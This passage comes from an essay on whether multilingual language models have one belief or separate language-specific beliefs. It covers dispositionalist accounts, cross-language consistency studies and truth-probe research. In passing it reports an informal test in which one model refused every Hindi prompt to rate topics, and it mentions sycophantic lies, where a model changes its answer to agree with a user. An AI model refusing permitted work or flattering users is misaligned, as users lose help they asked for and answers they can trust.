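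Schwitzgebel also appeals to why people care about beliefs. We want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees so that we can predict what she will say, feel and infer, and her neural architecture matters only so far as it supports those things. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot in French wants to know what it will say in French.

Some philosophers, including Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, object that superficialism is unscientific, because a science of belief should describe the architecture that underlies behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that such a science would cover only human or mammalian belief, while an account of belief in general shouldn't depend on the details of one species. This reply works well for aliens and robots but is less convincing for a single model, whose architecture may be the only explanation of why a group of its French answers goes together.

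Schwitzgebel thinks that a system with no conscious experiences could at best be a borderline believer. For such systems he defines a thinner notion, belief*, which requires only the right behavioural dispositions and cognitive dispositions that can be defined in terms of behaviour. A language model believes* a claim if it

- consistently outputs the claim, or text of similar content, when asked directly
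- often does so when the claim is relevant to something else it is writing
- rarely outputs a denial of the claim or a profession of ignorance
- commonly combines the claim with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions that matter to its output
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it gets new evidence.

These conditions are not limited to questions in one language. If French and English questions both count, Claude v2 does not meet the first condition for either figure, because "119" is not similar in content to "75" in any language.

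Schwitzgebel thought in March 2025 that language models generally failed these conditions, except for common knowledge such as the capital of France. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded cobalt. That model is old now, but the example shows that a model can fail the conditions for a belief* within a single reply in one language.

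### In between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that each belief has a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. To have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. He gives the example of Geraldine, who matches only part of the stereotype for believing that her teenage son smokes marijuana, which he does. Over lunch she sincerely tells a friend that he has no such problem, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his denials. Schwitzgebel says that she is between believing and not believing that he smokes, and that once we have described what she is disposed to do and when, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

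This explains what it means to say that a model has no determinate belief. It also differs from saying that Geraldine is unsure. Someone who is 60 percent confident about an election hesitates whenever the subject comes up, but Geraldine is quite confident at lunch and quite confident of the opposite at night. Similarly, if a model is confident of 75 in English and of 119 in French, averaging its credences gives an inaccurate description of it in both languages. Schwitzgebel could accept a separate credence for each language as a description of the model's dispositions without concluding that it has two beliefs.

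Some departures from a stereotype don't count against a belief. Schwitzgebel's example is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. He will agree that there is, but only if he hears the question, has not decided to lie, and understands the language. If a guest asks in a language Joe doesn't know, his silence is excused, and he would answer normally if the guest switched to English.

Joe doesn't confidently state something else in the other language, as Claude v2 does when it answers in French about Pollard. A defender of one belief state might still excuse the French answer, since the model gives 75 again as soon as the user switches to English. This excuse is more plausible if only that one answer is off. If Claude v2 also says in French that Pollard has made a hundred in a T20 international, the departure affects many dispositions and is hard to excuse in a model that writes fluent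 French. EuroLLM's failures in Welsh are more like Joe's silence.

Schwitzgebel admits in *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015) that this account struggles to explain what has gone wrong in many in-between cases. A person who is outgoing at work and shy at parties has mixed dispositions but has made no mistake, whereas Geraldine, whose dispositions are also mixed, seems to be failing at something. If a model answers 75 in one language and 119 in another, we can at least say that one of the answers is false, but that is a complaint about the answer, and it would apply equally if the model gave the same false answer in every language.

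### Three patterns of answers

Suppose researchers ask a model for Pollard's best score 100 times in English and 100 times in French, varying the wording. To describe the results they can use entropy, this time as a measure of how much the answers vary. If $R$ is the answer and $L$ the language of the question, the mutual information

$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L)$$

is the amount by which knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

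| Pattern | English answers | French answers | $H(R)$ | $H(R \mid L)$ | $I(R;L)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | always 75 | always 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable split | always 75 | always 119 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scatter | half 75, half 119 | half 75, half 119 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a model's answers agree across languages and fit its answers to related questions, a dispositionalist ascribes one belief to it, regardless of how the model produces those answers. If the model always answers 119, the dispositionalist ascribes one false belief.

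Dispositionalists can disagree about a stable split. Lewis's rule implies that the model believes both figures. Schwitzgebel would call it an in-between case, describe the split, and choose how to talk about it based on the purpose of the description. His example is a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure what Pilgrims were. We may say that she believes it if we are discussing her history quiz, and hesitate otherwise. Similarly, it would be fair to tell someone who will only use the model in French that "it thinks the score is 119", but misleading to describe the model as a whole that way.

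If the answers are scattered, the model has no belief about the score, though it may well believe that Pollard is a cricketer. Explaining this pattern does not require separate English and French beliefs.

Researchers cannot tell a stable split from scatter if they have only one answer in each language. $H(R \mid L)$ is then always zero, so any disagreement between languages looks like a perfect split. Claude v2's four figures in six languages could therefore come from either pattern. To tell which, researchers also have to vary the question within each language.

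### Asking one question in several forms

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, treated languages as different ways of presenting the same content. They took the idea from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who observed that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present one object, Venus, in different ways. Someone who knows the two names are interchangeable should answer questions about Venus the same way whichever name the question uses.

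One study tested a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023 in English, German and Chinese. The model translated each task itself, so that both versions should mean the same by its own standards, and then answered both. When judging whether two sentences were paraphrases, it gave matching answers in 70 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the languages. When judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, it gave matching answers in 63 to 74 percent.

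A larger study, *From Form(s) to Meaning* by Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), added simple factual questions and used a later version of GPT-3.5 in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. The researchers also made two comparisons that a dispositionalist needs. They asked the model the same English question twice, to see how much its answers vary by chance, and they asked it English paraphrases. On questions about Olympic downhill medals, the model's answers agreed 88.9 percent of the time when the wording was identical, but only 61.5 percent of the time when the question was paraphrased in English. For one medal from 1988, the model named Brigitte Oertli when asked in the original wording and Karin Dedler when asked the paraphrase.

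If rewording within English can have this effect, disagreement between English and German answers is weak evidence that a model has separate English and German beliefs. On that subject, GPT-3.5 looks closer to the scattered pattern.

Language itself had some effect. The model was generally more accurate when the language matched the subject. When asked in Dutch when Dutch writers were born, for example, it was almost 4 percentage points more accurate than its average for those writers across all the languages. Poor translation explains little of the inconsistency. When Ohmer and colleagues kept only the best translations of the more complex tasks, consistency changed by less than 3 points in either direction.

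GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The studies are more useful for their method, which compares a change of language with other changes that should make no difference.

### One polyglot or many monolinguals

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, applied a similar method to values. They call a model a polyglot if it answers the same way in every language, and a multitude if its answer depends on the language, as if it contained many monolingual models. They took their questions from the European Values Study, a large international survey, and used human translations in eight languages. Respondents answer on a five-point scale, usually from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

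Each question had 5,760 prompts, which combined the eight languages with 120 orders of the answers, two kinds of symbol for the options and three ways of ending the prompt. The option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer, so the answers did not depend on random sampling. More than 30 open-weight models answered ten questions, and the seven most consistent then answered 24.

Even these seven were not very consistent. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave its most common answer on 59 percent of prompts on average, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When Labat and colleagues merged the answers into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", the figure rose to 77 percent.

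Across the seven models, knowing the language reduced uncertainty about the answer by 0.19 to 0.35 bits on average. Knowing the type of symbol or the ending of the prompt reduced it by at most 0.03 bits. Knowing the order of the answers reduced it almost as much as knowing the language, but that figure is inflated because there were 120 orders and only eight languages. After correcting for this, Labat and colleagues found that language was the most informative of the four factors for every model. They conclude that the models have language-specific behaviour on some questions and are neither polyglots nor multitudes overall.

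The total entropy of the answers averaged between 1.45 and 1.91 bits, so by these figures language accounts for about 11 to 20 percent of the variation, depending on the model. If a model were a multitude in the strict sense, with one firm opinion per language, language would account for 100 percent. On average, these models' answers vary mostly within each language, though the language does shift how often each answer appears.

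The averages hide large differences between questions. All seven models rejected sexist hiring in all eight languages. They also agreed, with one neutral exception on each question, that same-sex couples make equally good parents and that taxes should help prevent pollution. A dispositionalist can ascribe a single attitude here, at least if the model also acts on it. Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have produced this agreement. Language made the most difference to four questions, which covered the place of work in life, children's duty to ailing parents, and whether having children is a duty to society. Knowing the language reduced uncertainty about the answers to these by 0.38 to 0.56 bits on the three-point scale. For two of the four, total uncertainty averaged about 1.35 bits, so language explains less than a third of the variation even there.

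These figures are averages over seven models, so an individual model could still split cleanly on a particular question. The study is also limited as evidence for ascribing beliefs, because it did not test paraphrases and a model's most probable option letter doesn't always match what it writes when it answers freely. The models date from 2024.

More recent models also vary with language. In a small informal test in 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and smaller versions of both rated topics from 0 to 100 on how important and positive they are for society. With Arabic prompts, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for religion. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were comparatively stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer all 20 times it was asked in Hindi, which it did in no other language.

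The test repeated each prompt 20 times, so the differences are unlikely to come from stray answers. But it covered only a few topics and four languages, reduced each judgement to one number and used translations that may not preserve meaning perfectly. Its author warns against treating it as proof of a coherent set of values for each language. A dispositionalist should agree, because a score for "abortion" reflects only one of the many dispositions that make up an attitude to it. The score could also differ between languages because the words differ in meaning or because the model infers a different audience.

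### Weighing representations against dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein think that most theories of belief require both internal representations and dispositions to act, and they assess the two separately. They draw five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature: internal states should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They judge that language models meet all five to a substantial degree. They say it is still open whether models also have the stable dispositions that beliefs and desires require.

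Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A slightly different prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal based on one view of the world. They note that this is also a problem for representationalists, who look for beliefs inside the model. If an internal state doesn't guide behaviour reliably across prompts, it is doubtful whether it is a belief, however accurately it represents the world. So even representationalists can't treat shared features as sufficient for a shared belief.

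They offer two possible replies. One is that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. In the Pollard case, an English agent believes the answer is 75, a French agent believes it is 119, and neither contradicts itself. This reply seems too easy. It would also mean that when a model gives the same answer in every language, many short-lived agents are agreeing with one another. And it doesn't explain why French sessions resemble one another more than they resemble English ones, if they do.

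The other reply is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. That could explain why a model rates religion higher in Arabic. It doesn't explain Pollard's score well, because French speakers have no obvious reason to prefer 119.

### A system that only looks answers up

The standard objection to all these views is that two systems could behave exactly alike even if one thinks and the other only looks up its answers. The philosopher Ned Block made the objection famous by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every stage of every conversation. Few people would say that this machine believes anything.

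A strict behaviourist has to disagree. Schwitzgebel points out that on such a view even an object of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted as a believer does, although he adds that no such object is physically possible. His own view can treat the machine differently, because the machine presumably has no conscious experiences. It would still have beliefs*, though, and most people would ascribe only these to a language model.

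A real model can't be a table of this kind and has to produce most of its answers in some other way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Even if only one token in a hundred made sense at each point, about $10^{54}$ would remain, far more than the $7 \times 10^{10}$ parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model in Labat and colleagues' study.

Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that models do more than memorise. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it, and the model later played those games as well as the others. Another model, trained on a form of arithmetic, first memorised the examples and did badly on new ones. With much more training, it learned a general method and solved those too.

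This evidence doesn't help much with Pollard, since nobody can work out a cricketer's best score from general principles. A model, like a person, must have stored it. The stored figure is a belief only if it also guides the system's other answers.

The objection also applies to multilingual models, since a model might give the same answer in English and French only because it memorised the same fact twice. Ohmer and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones for this reason. If a model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German, it probably didn't learn that mistake independently in each language, whereas it could easily have learned the correct answer, Rabat, twice. GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when its English answer was right, which suggests that some of its consistency came from learning the same fact separately in each language.

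For a dispositionalist, a fact that a model learned separately in English and French can still be one belief if the two entries behave as one. But if developers retrained the model on a correction in English only, the French answer might stay the same, and the two answers would then consistently disagree. Dispositionalists therefore need to test how answers change, as well as whether they agree at one time. A large enough imaginary lookup table would also pass these tests, so the objection still counts against the claim that behaviour settles belief in every conceivable case. It gives much less reason to distrust behavioural tests of actual models.

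### Whether models behave richly enough

Herrmann and Levinstein raise a more practical objection, that models show too little behaviour to study. In 2024 they pointed out that models did no long-term planning, had no bodies and no robust way of acting on the world. It was also unclear whether models had preferences from which anyone could infer their beliefs.

Part of this is now out of date, as Levinstein's later paper with Goldstein explains. Coding agents divide a task into steps, write and test code across many files, and revise their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein say that an interpretivist would naturally describe such an agent as having beliefs about the state of the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. They still hold that we have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, and they give three reasons for caution: a user sets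 the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of habits that depend on the prompt.

The lack of memory is the weakest of these reasons, because developers can connect a model to stored notes. An agent that wrote down "119" while working in French might read the note in a later English session and use it. The belief would belong to the model together with its notes and would no longer be confined to one language.

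A goal set by the user can even help a researcher, because it partly replaces the bets that economists use with people. Suppose an agent is asked in French to list every cricketer who has made a hundred in a T20 international, checking as few records as possible. If it treats 119 as Pollard's best score, it should include him without checking. If it later finds a record giving his best as 75, it should look for an explanation. An agent that had only produced "119" as a likely string of digits would have no reason to do either. The researcher would then run the same task in English, and vary the wording in both languages to check that the results didn't depend on phrasing.

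Tools can also hide what a model believes. An agent that can look up every score will give the same list in English and French because it reads the same record book, whatever figures it would have given from memory. An interpretivist can say that, after reading the page, the agent believes the score is 75, but this doesn't show whether it had one opinion, two or none before it looked.

All the multilingual studies described here examine only single answers to single questions. They test whether a model outputs a claim when asked, which is only the first of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, and barely test whether it uses the claim in the rest of what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein's complaint therefore still applies to the behavioural evidence about language and belief, though models can now do enough for researchers to collect better evidence.

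## Whether a shared concept amounts to a shared belief

For a representationalist, a belief is an internal state that the model uses as true, so better behavioural evidence would not be enough. Shared features seem to supply part of such a state. A model might use the same features for Paris, France and capital cities in English and in French. But those features could all be active when the model reads "Paris is the capital of France", "Paris is not the capital of France", or a novel in which the government has moved to Lyon. The same concepts appear in many claims, and a believer accepts only some of them. Shared concepts therefore show that a model can represent the same claims in two languages, but not that it accepts the same ones.

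### Denials and stories

Negation is an example of how far languages can share a concept in a model without any belief being involved. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) used 150 sentence pairs in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The sentences in a pair differed only in whether they contained a negation, and the average difference between their activations gave a direction for negation in that language. The researchers then added this direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model translated sentences from another language.

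Adding the direction usually made the model translate a positive sentence as a negative one, and subtracting it did the opposite. Across six models, a direction taken from one language worked on the others in an average of about 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the three models tested further, a direction taken from English also worked on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian.

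This is good causal evidence for a shared concept of negation. But a model can combine the right concepts to translate "Paris is not the capital of France" into French without taking the sentence to be true. Nguyen and colleagues tested only translation, which doesn't require the model to judge whether a sentence is true.

A statement can be correct about a story and false about the world. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Probes trained on facts about the world also worked on facts about fiction, such as who carried the ring to Mordor in *The Lord of the Rings*. A model can represent "Frodo carried the ring to Mordor" as correct without believing that Frodo existed. The direction these probes find is closer to belief than a feature for Paris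 is, but it may only separate statements that are correct in context from those that are not.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation of truth is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can satisfy each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the verdicts a probe reads from the model be mostly right on claims the model should know. Researchers ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and false beliefs would not explain it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language has to assume the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Researchers should therefore first check a probe on easy claims, rather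 than on one like Pollard's highest score, and only then use it to look for false beliefs.

Coherence requires a probe's outputs to be consistent with each other. If the probe classifies a claim as true, it should classify the claim's negation as false, and rewording the claim should not change the result. The probe should also work on claims joined by "and" or "or". Herrmann and Levinstein argue that without enough coherence, we can't understand the model as having roughly one view of the world.

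Uniformity requires that one way of reading truth from a model work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If a model encodes truth along the same line for two subjects but swaps the true and false ends, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two codes.

Finally, the model has to use the representation. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a user tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then shift the model's activation for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation affects its advice much as a belief would.

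They argue that accuracy alone is not enough. In an earlier paper, they tested probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so the probes had not picked up truth in general.

Herrmann and Levinstein also report what they call weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false can differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. A model might therefore track truth with different methods for different kinds of claim. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

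It could still have a single belief state, like the toy model whose code for truth was reversed in French.

### Extending the criteria to translations

Herrmann and Levinstein do not apply their criteria to multilingual models, but their proposal can be extended to them. Because a good translation keeps a sentence's meaning, coherence across languages would require the same verdict on a sentence and its translation. Uniformity would require the model to represent truth in the same way in both languages, so that a probe trained on English statements also works on French ones. The representation would also have to be accurate, and the model would have to use it, in each language.

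Coherence and uniformity can come apart, which gives four possibilities.

| | Same verdicts in English and French | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same code for truth | One set of claims in one code | Two sets of claims in one code |
| Different codes | One set of claims in two codes | Two sets of claims in two codes |

If belief were just a matter of which claims a model takes to be true, the columns alone would determine whether it has one belief state or several. The rows would still help us find out which column a model belongs in. If a model uses different codes for different languages, an apparent conflict may only mean that one of the two probes is bad.

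### One code with two verdicts

The most instructive combination is a shared code with different verdicts. Suppose researchers find a truth direction that works equally well on easy claims in English and French. They compute a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ for each claim, where a positive number means true, and get these invented results:

| Claim | Score in English | Score in French |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | +3.1 | +2.9 |
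| Rome is the capital of France | −3.0 | −2.8 |
| Pollard's highest T20 international score is 75 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| Pollard's highest T20 international score is 119 | −1.9 | +2.2 |

The first two rows suggest that the code is the same in both languages. Given that, the last two suggest that the model treats 75 as true in English and 119 as true in French.

The two languages share both the concepts and the representation of truth here, yet the verdicts conflict. A defender of one belief state should therefore drop the argument that shared concepts lead to shared beliefs. The defender could still say that the model failed to access its belief in French, provided that the French scores for related claims mostly fit 75.

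If a model treated a claim as true in one language but not in another, that would support the view that it has several belief states, with evidence that lists of neurons and clusters of activations could not provide. One such claim would not be enough to establish a separate belief state, however. Related claims would have to differ between the languages in the same way, and the model would have to rely on these judgments when it answers.

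Unstable scores would support the view that the model has no determinate belief. Scores of +0.1 and −0.1 have opposite signs but are hardly evidence of two opinions, and a score that changes sign when the French is reworded isn't evidence of any opinion. A probe that can only classify statements as "true" or "false" hides both problems. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of probe on 16 models. Only one kind of probe, which sorts statements into more than two classes, found directions that were robust, transferred to other data and affected the models' output.

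By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, each conflict makes the representation a little less coherent. If a model conflicts on 20 claims out of 10,000, it makes sense to say that it has one view of the world with a few divided opinions. If it conflicts on 3,000, it doesn't. (A dispositionalist would treat all of these scores only as predictions of what the model will say and do.)

Probe errors can also look like conflicts between languages. Suppose a model represents each claim as true in both of two languages or false in both, but the probe misclassifies 5 percent of claims in each language. If the errors are independent, the probe's results will differ between the languages on 9.5 percent of claims (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). To distinguish real conflicts from probe errors, researchers would need to find the same conflicts again with reworded claims, and preferably with a different kind of probe.

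### Whether truth has one code even in English

All this assumes that a model has a truth direction, and researchers dispute how general such directions are even within one language. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examined Marks and Tegmark's published results by checking how well a classifier could do using only the statements' wording. In one test, Marks and Tegmark had trained a probe on positive and negated statements about cities and tried it on negated statements about what Spanish words mean. The probe was right 96 percent of the time in one Llama 2 model and 99 percent in another, while the wording-only classifier was right 50 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the probe had found more than wording.

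In another test, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another classified only 7 percent of "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 55 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model. The 7 percent score is far worse than guessing. The smaller model's probe may have learned to detect whether the first number is larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. If an English probe scored 7 percent on French statements, researchers would have to consider a similar explanation before concluding that the model has contradictory beliefs in the two languages.

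Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that when a truth probe fails on negated statements, the cause is usually the model and not the probe. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models of increasing ability. The probes failed on every topic in the weakest models and succeeded on every topic in the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The researchers therefore question Herrmann and Levinstein's conclusion that the probing methods were at fault. However, they counted anything better than guessing as a success, which is a low bar. The trend still suggests that stronger models represent truth more uniformly, at least across negation.

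Ying and colleagues found that a probe can fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists. Their probes worked well across facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than guessing at detecting sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all of these at once worked on all of them, so there was a direction that covered them all, but training on one kind of truth didn't find it. They conclude that general truth directions coexist with more specialised ones.

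They also found that the usual way of comparing two directions can mislead. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension the same weight, but their activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. They therefore used a version weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

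A version of cosine similarity that ignores differences along dimensions where the activations hardly vary explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine between an English and a French truth direction would therefore be poor evidence that the model represents truth differently in the two languages.

Ying and colleagues' result about use poses the biggest problem for the idea of one belief state. Pushing a model's activations along the specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced this relative confidence. If languages work the same way, a model could have a truth direction common to English and French but barely use it, relying mostly on separate directions for each language, and probes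 alone would not reveal this.

### Probes that cross from one language to another

Researchers began testing truth probes across languages only around 2024. *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) trained probes in various languages on Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using statements about cities and a task about positive and negative opinions. It compared the probes' directions with the English one by cosine similarity, a method with the weakness that Ying and colleagues describe. Bürger and colleagues also showed briefly that year that probes trained on English statements work to some extent on German ones.

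Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. Most of it used questions with true or false premises. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise because OpenAI released it. For each of eight languages, they trained a probe at each layer to tell the two kinds of question apart, then tested each probe on the other languages.

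In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred between languages worst near the input and best at layer 19, in the upper middle of the model. Even there, the probe trained on English was 89 percent accurate on English questions but only 79 percent accurate on Khmer ones. Probes trained on Khmer, which has little training text, transferred well to other languages, while probes trained on languages with plenty of text did worse on Khmer.

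Xiao and colleagues suggest that the features a Khmer probe relies on are also present in English, but not the other way round. If so, the model may have one code common to both languages, plus extra cues in English that the English probe relies on and that are missing in Khmer. In that case, the drop from 89 to 79 percent is not evidence of two separate codes.

They also tried two ways of converting one language's activations before applying another language's probe, and these say more about uniformity. The first, mean shifting, adds the difference $\Delta$ between the two languages' average activations:

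$$w \cdot (h + \Delta) + b = w \cdot h + (b + w \cdot \Delta).$$

Mean shifting moves only the probe's threshold between true and false and leaves the direction $w$ unchanged. It improved transfer a great deal, which means that much of the original gap came from the threshold rather than the direction.

The second method multiplies the activation by a matrix $A$ that the researchers fitted to translated pairs of questions:

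$$w \cdot (A h) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot h + b.$$

Converting one language's representations with a linear map $A$ and then applying another language's probe $w$ is the same as using a new direction, $A^\top w$, for the first language. This conversion nearly closed the remaining gap in accuracy. In Qwen2.5-14B, a Malay probe classified converted Khmer questions with 88 percent accuracy, higher than Khmer's own probe.

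By Herrmann and Levinstein's strict standard, the second method uses a different code for each language. But they also say that uniformity depends on the methods available, and that a more elaborate decoder could count as uniform if it worked everywhere. The matrix is derived from pairs of translations, without using information about which questions have false premises. If researchers can work out the Khmer code from the English code and ordinary translations, it seems reasonable to treat the two as versions of one code.

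These results are about uniformity, and a probe can transfer well between languages and still give many conflicting verdicts. A probe that is right on 89 percent of English questions and 79 percent of their Khmer translations could give matching verdicts on as few as 68 percent of them, if its errors never overlap, or as many as 90 percent, if they overlap as much as possible. To test coherence, researchers would have to compare verdicts question by question.

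A false premise also differs slightly from a false belief. A probe might detect that "Google" and "release ChatGPT" are an odd pairing even if the model has no belief about who released ChatGPT. Xiao and colleagues also translated plain true and false statements from English into seven other languages. When they trained a classifier on all eight languages together, a single direction appeared to separate the true statements from the false ones. They show this separation in a plot but don't give an accuracy figure for it. A direction fitted to all the languages at once also may not be one that the model uses in each of them.

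### Truth that the model encodes but does not report

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (*Fair Fact-Checking*, 2026) compared probes with models' answers. They asked eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, for a one-word verdict, "TRUE" or "FALSE", on 1,500 claims in eight languages. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

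| | English | Average of the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own verdicts | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Probes | 0.935 | 0.910 |

The probes scored higher than the models' own verdicts in both columns, and their scores dropped less outside English. The contrast was starkest in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its verdicts on Arabic claims scored 0.523, barely better than guessing, while a probe on its activations scored 0.871.

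The information was present in the Arabic runs, but the model's verdicts hardly depended on it. By the criterion of use, then, it goes too far to say that the model had the right beliefs but could not express them in Arabic. The score of 0.523 is not evidence of contrary beliefs either, since a model that firmly took true claims to be false in Arabic would score close to 0.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each language, so high scores do not show that the languages share a truth direction. Their intervention tells us more. They converted each activation at up to three layers with

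$$h' = (h - \mu_{\text{ar}})\,R + \mu_{\text{en}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{ar}}$ and $\mu_{\text{en}}$ are the average activations for Arabic and English, and $R$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings Arabic claims as close as possible to their English translations. The model then finished processing as usual. On claims that the researchers had not used for fitting, the Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Across all models and languages, the gap between English and the other languages shrank by 75 percent on average.

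A rotation followed by a shift is reversible, so it can't add information about a particular claim to the activation. The choice of rotation also matters, since a random one lowered the average score outside English from about 0.82 to 0.66, and one fitted to wrongly paired claims lowered it to 0.62. The later layers seem able to use the information once it is in the form they receive when the input is English.

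This is evidence against strict uniformity, especially in the smaller models. If English and Arabic differed only in their averages, the shift alone should have achieved nearly all of the improvement, but it achieved 43 percent, while the rotation achieved 74 percent. (The figures overlap, so they add up to more than 100.) As with Xiao and colleagues' matrix, the researchers fitted the rotation without using information about which claims were true, although they did use it to choose the layers. The codes for the two languages therefore differ, but one can be predicted from the other.

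One weakness of the paper is its set of 1,500 claims. The paper describes them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but the templates it lists account for all of them and include no news. Nearly three quarters are about twin cities, shared borders and official languages. A probe could do well on such claims by detecting that two names often occur together, without detecting whether the claims are true.

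After the correction, models still misjudged in other languages 12 percent of the claims they had judged correctly in English, down from 16 percent. Some of these errors may come from noise or bad translations. But researchers looking for cases where a model represents a claim the same way in two languages and judges it differently could start with these errors, because the correction has already removed much of the difference in representation.

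### Changing the truth direction in one language and testing another

None of these studies took a truth direction from one language and altered it while a model judged claims in another, and no published test that does exactly this has turned up, though one may exist. The closest experiments are by Nguyen and colleagues, who changed whether a translation was negative, and by Manev, who used a vector to shift a model's activations so that its answers to English prompts would resemble those it gives in Bulgarian, German or Spanish. Manev's answers moved closer in eight of nine test conditions, but the vector could carry anything that differs between the two sets of answers, not just what the model takes to be true.

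A direct test could adapt one that Marks and Tegmark ran in English. Researchers would find a truth direction from English statements by subtracting the average activation for false ones from the average for true ones. They would include negated statements, so that the direction doesn't just separate positive from negative sentences. They would find a French direction in the same way. Then they would give the model a French statement, ask whether it is true, and add the English direction to the activations for the statement. The outcome is the change in

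$$s = \log p(\textit{vrai}) - \log p(\textit{faux}),$$

where *vrai* and *faux* are French for "true" and "false". They would repeat this with the French direction at the same strength and compute

$$T = \frac{\Delta s \text{ from the English direction}}{\Delta s \text{ from the French direction}}.$$

If $T$ is close to 1, the model can use the English code for truth when it works in French. If $T$ is close to 0, the model has a French code that the English direction does not affect. A negative value would suggest a reversed code. If the French direction has no effect either, $T$ cannot be interpreted, and the model has failed the test of use in French. $T$ could also be above 1. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, English vectors were better at getting a chosen word into a sentence in another language than vectors from that language.

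The main risk is that the direction only makes the model more likely to say *vrai*. To rule this out, the researchers could ask in half of the trials whether the statement is false. If the direction represents truth, pushing towards truth should make the model more likely to answer no in those trials. The researchers should also compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length.

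A value of $T$ near 1 would show that the model represents truth in the same way in both languages, but the same claim could still score as true in one and false in the other. The researchers would next use the shared direction to score claims on which the model's answers conflict, such as the one about Pollard. If 119 scored as true in French and false in English, they could test whether the model's answers depend on the French result. They would put the French statement that Pollard has made a hundred in a T20 international into a prompt, shift its representation along that direction towards false, and ask for his highest score. If the statement works as a belief in French, the model should become less likely to answer 119.

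## Whether answers diverge in storage, in retrieval or in wording

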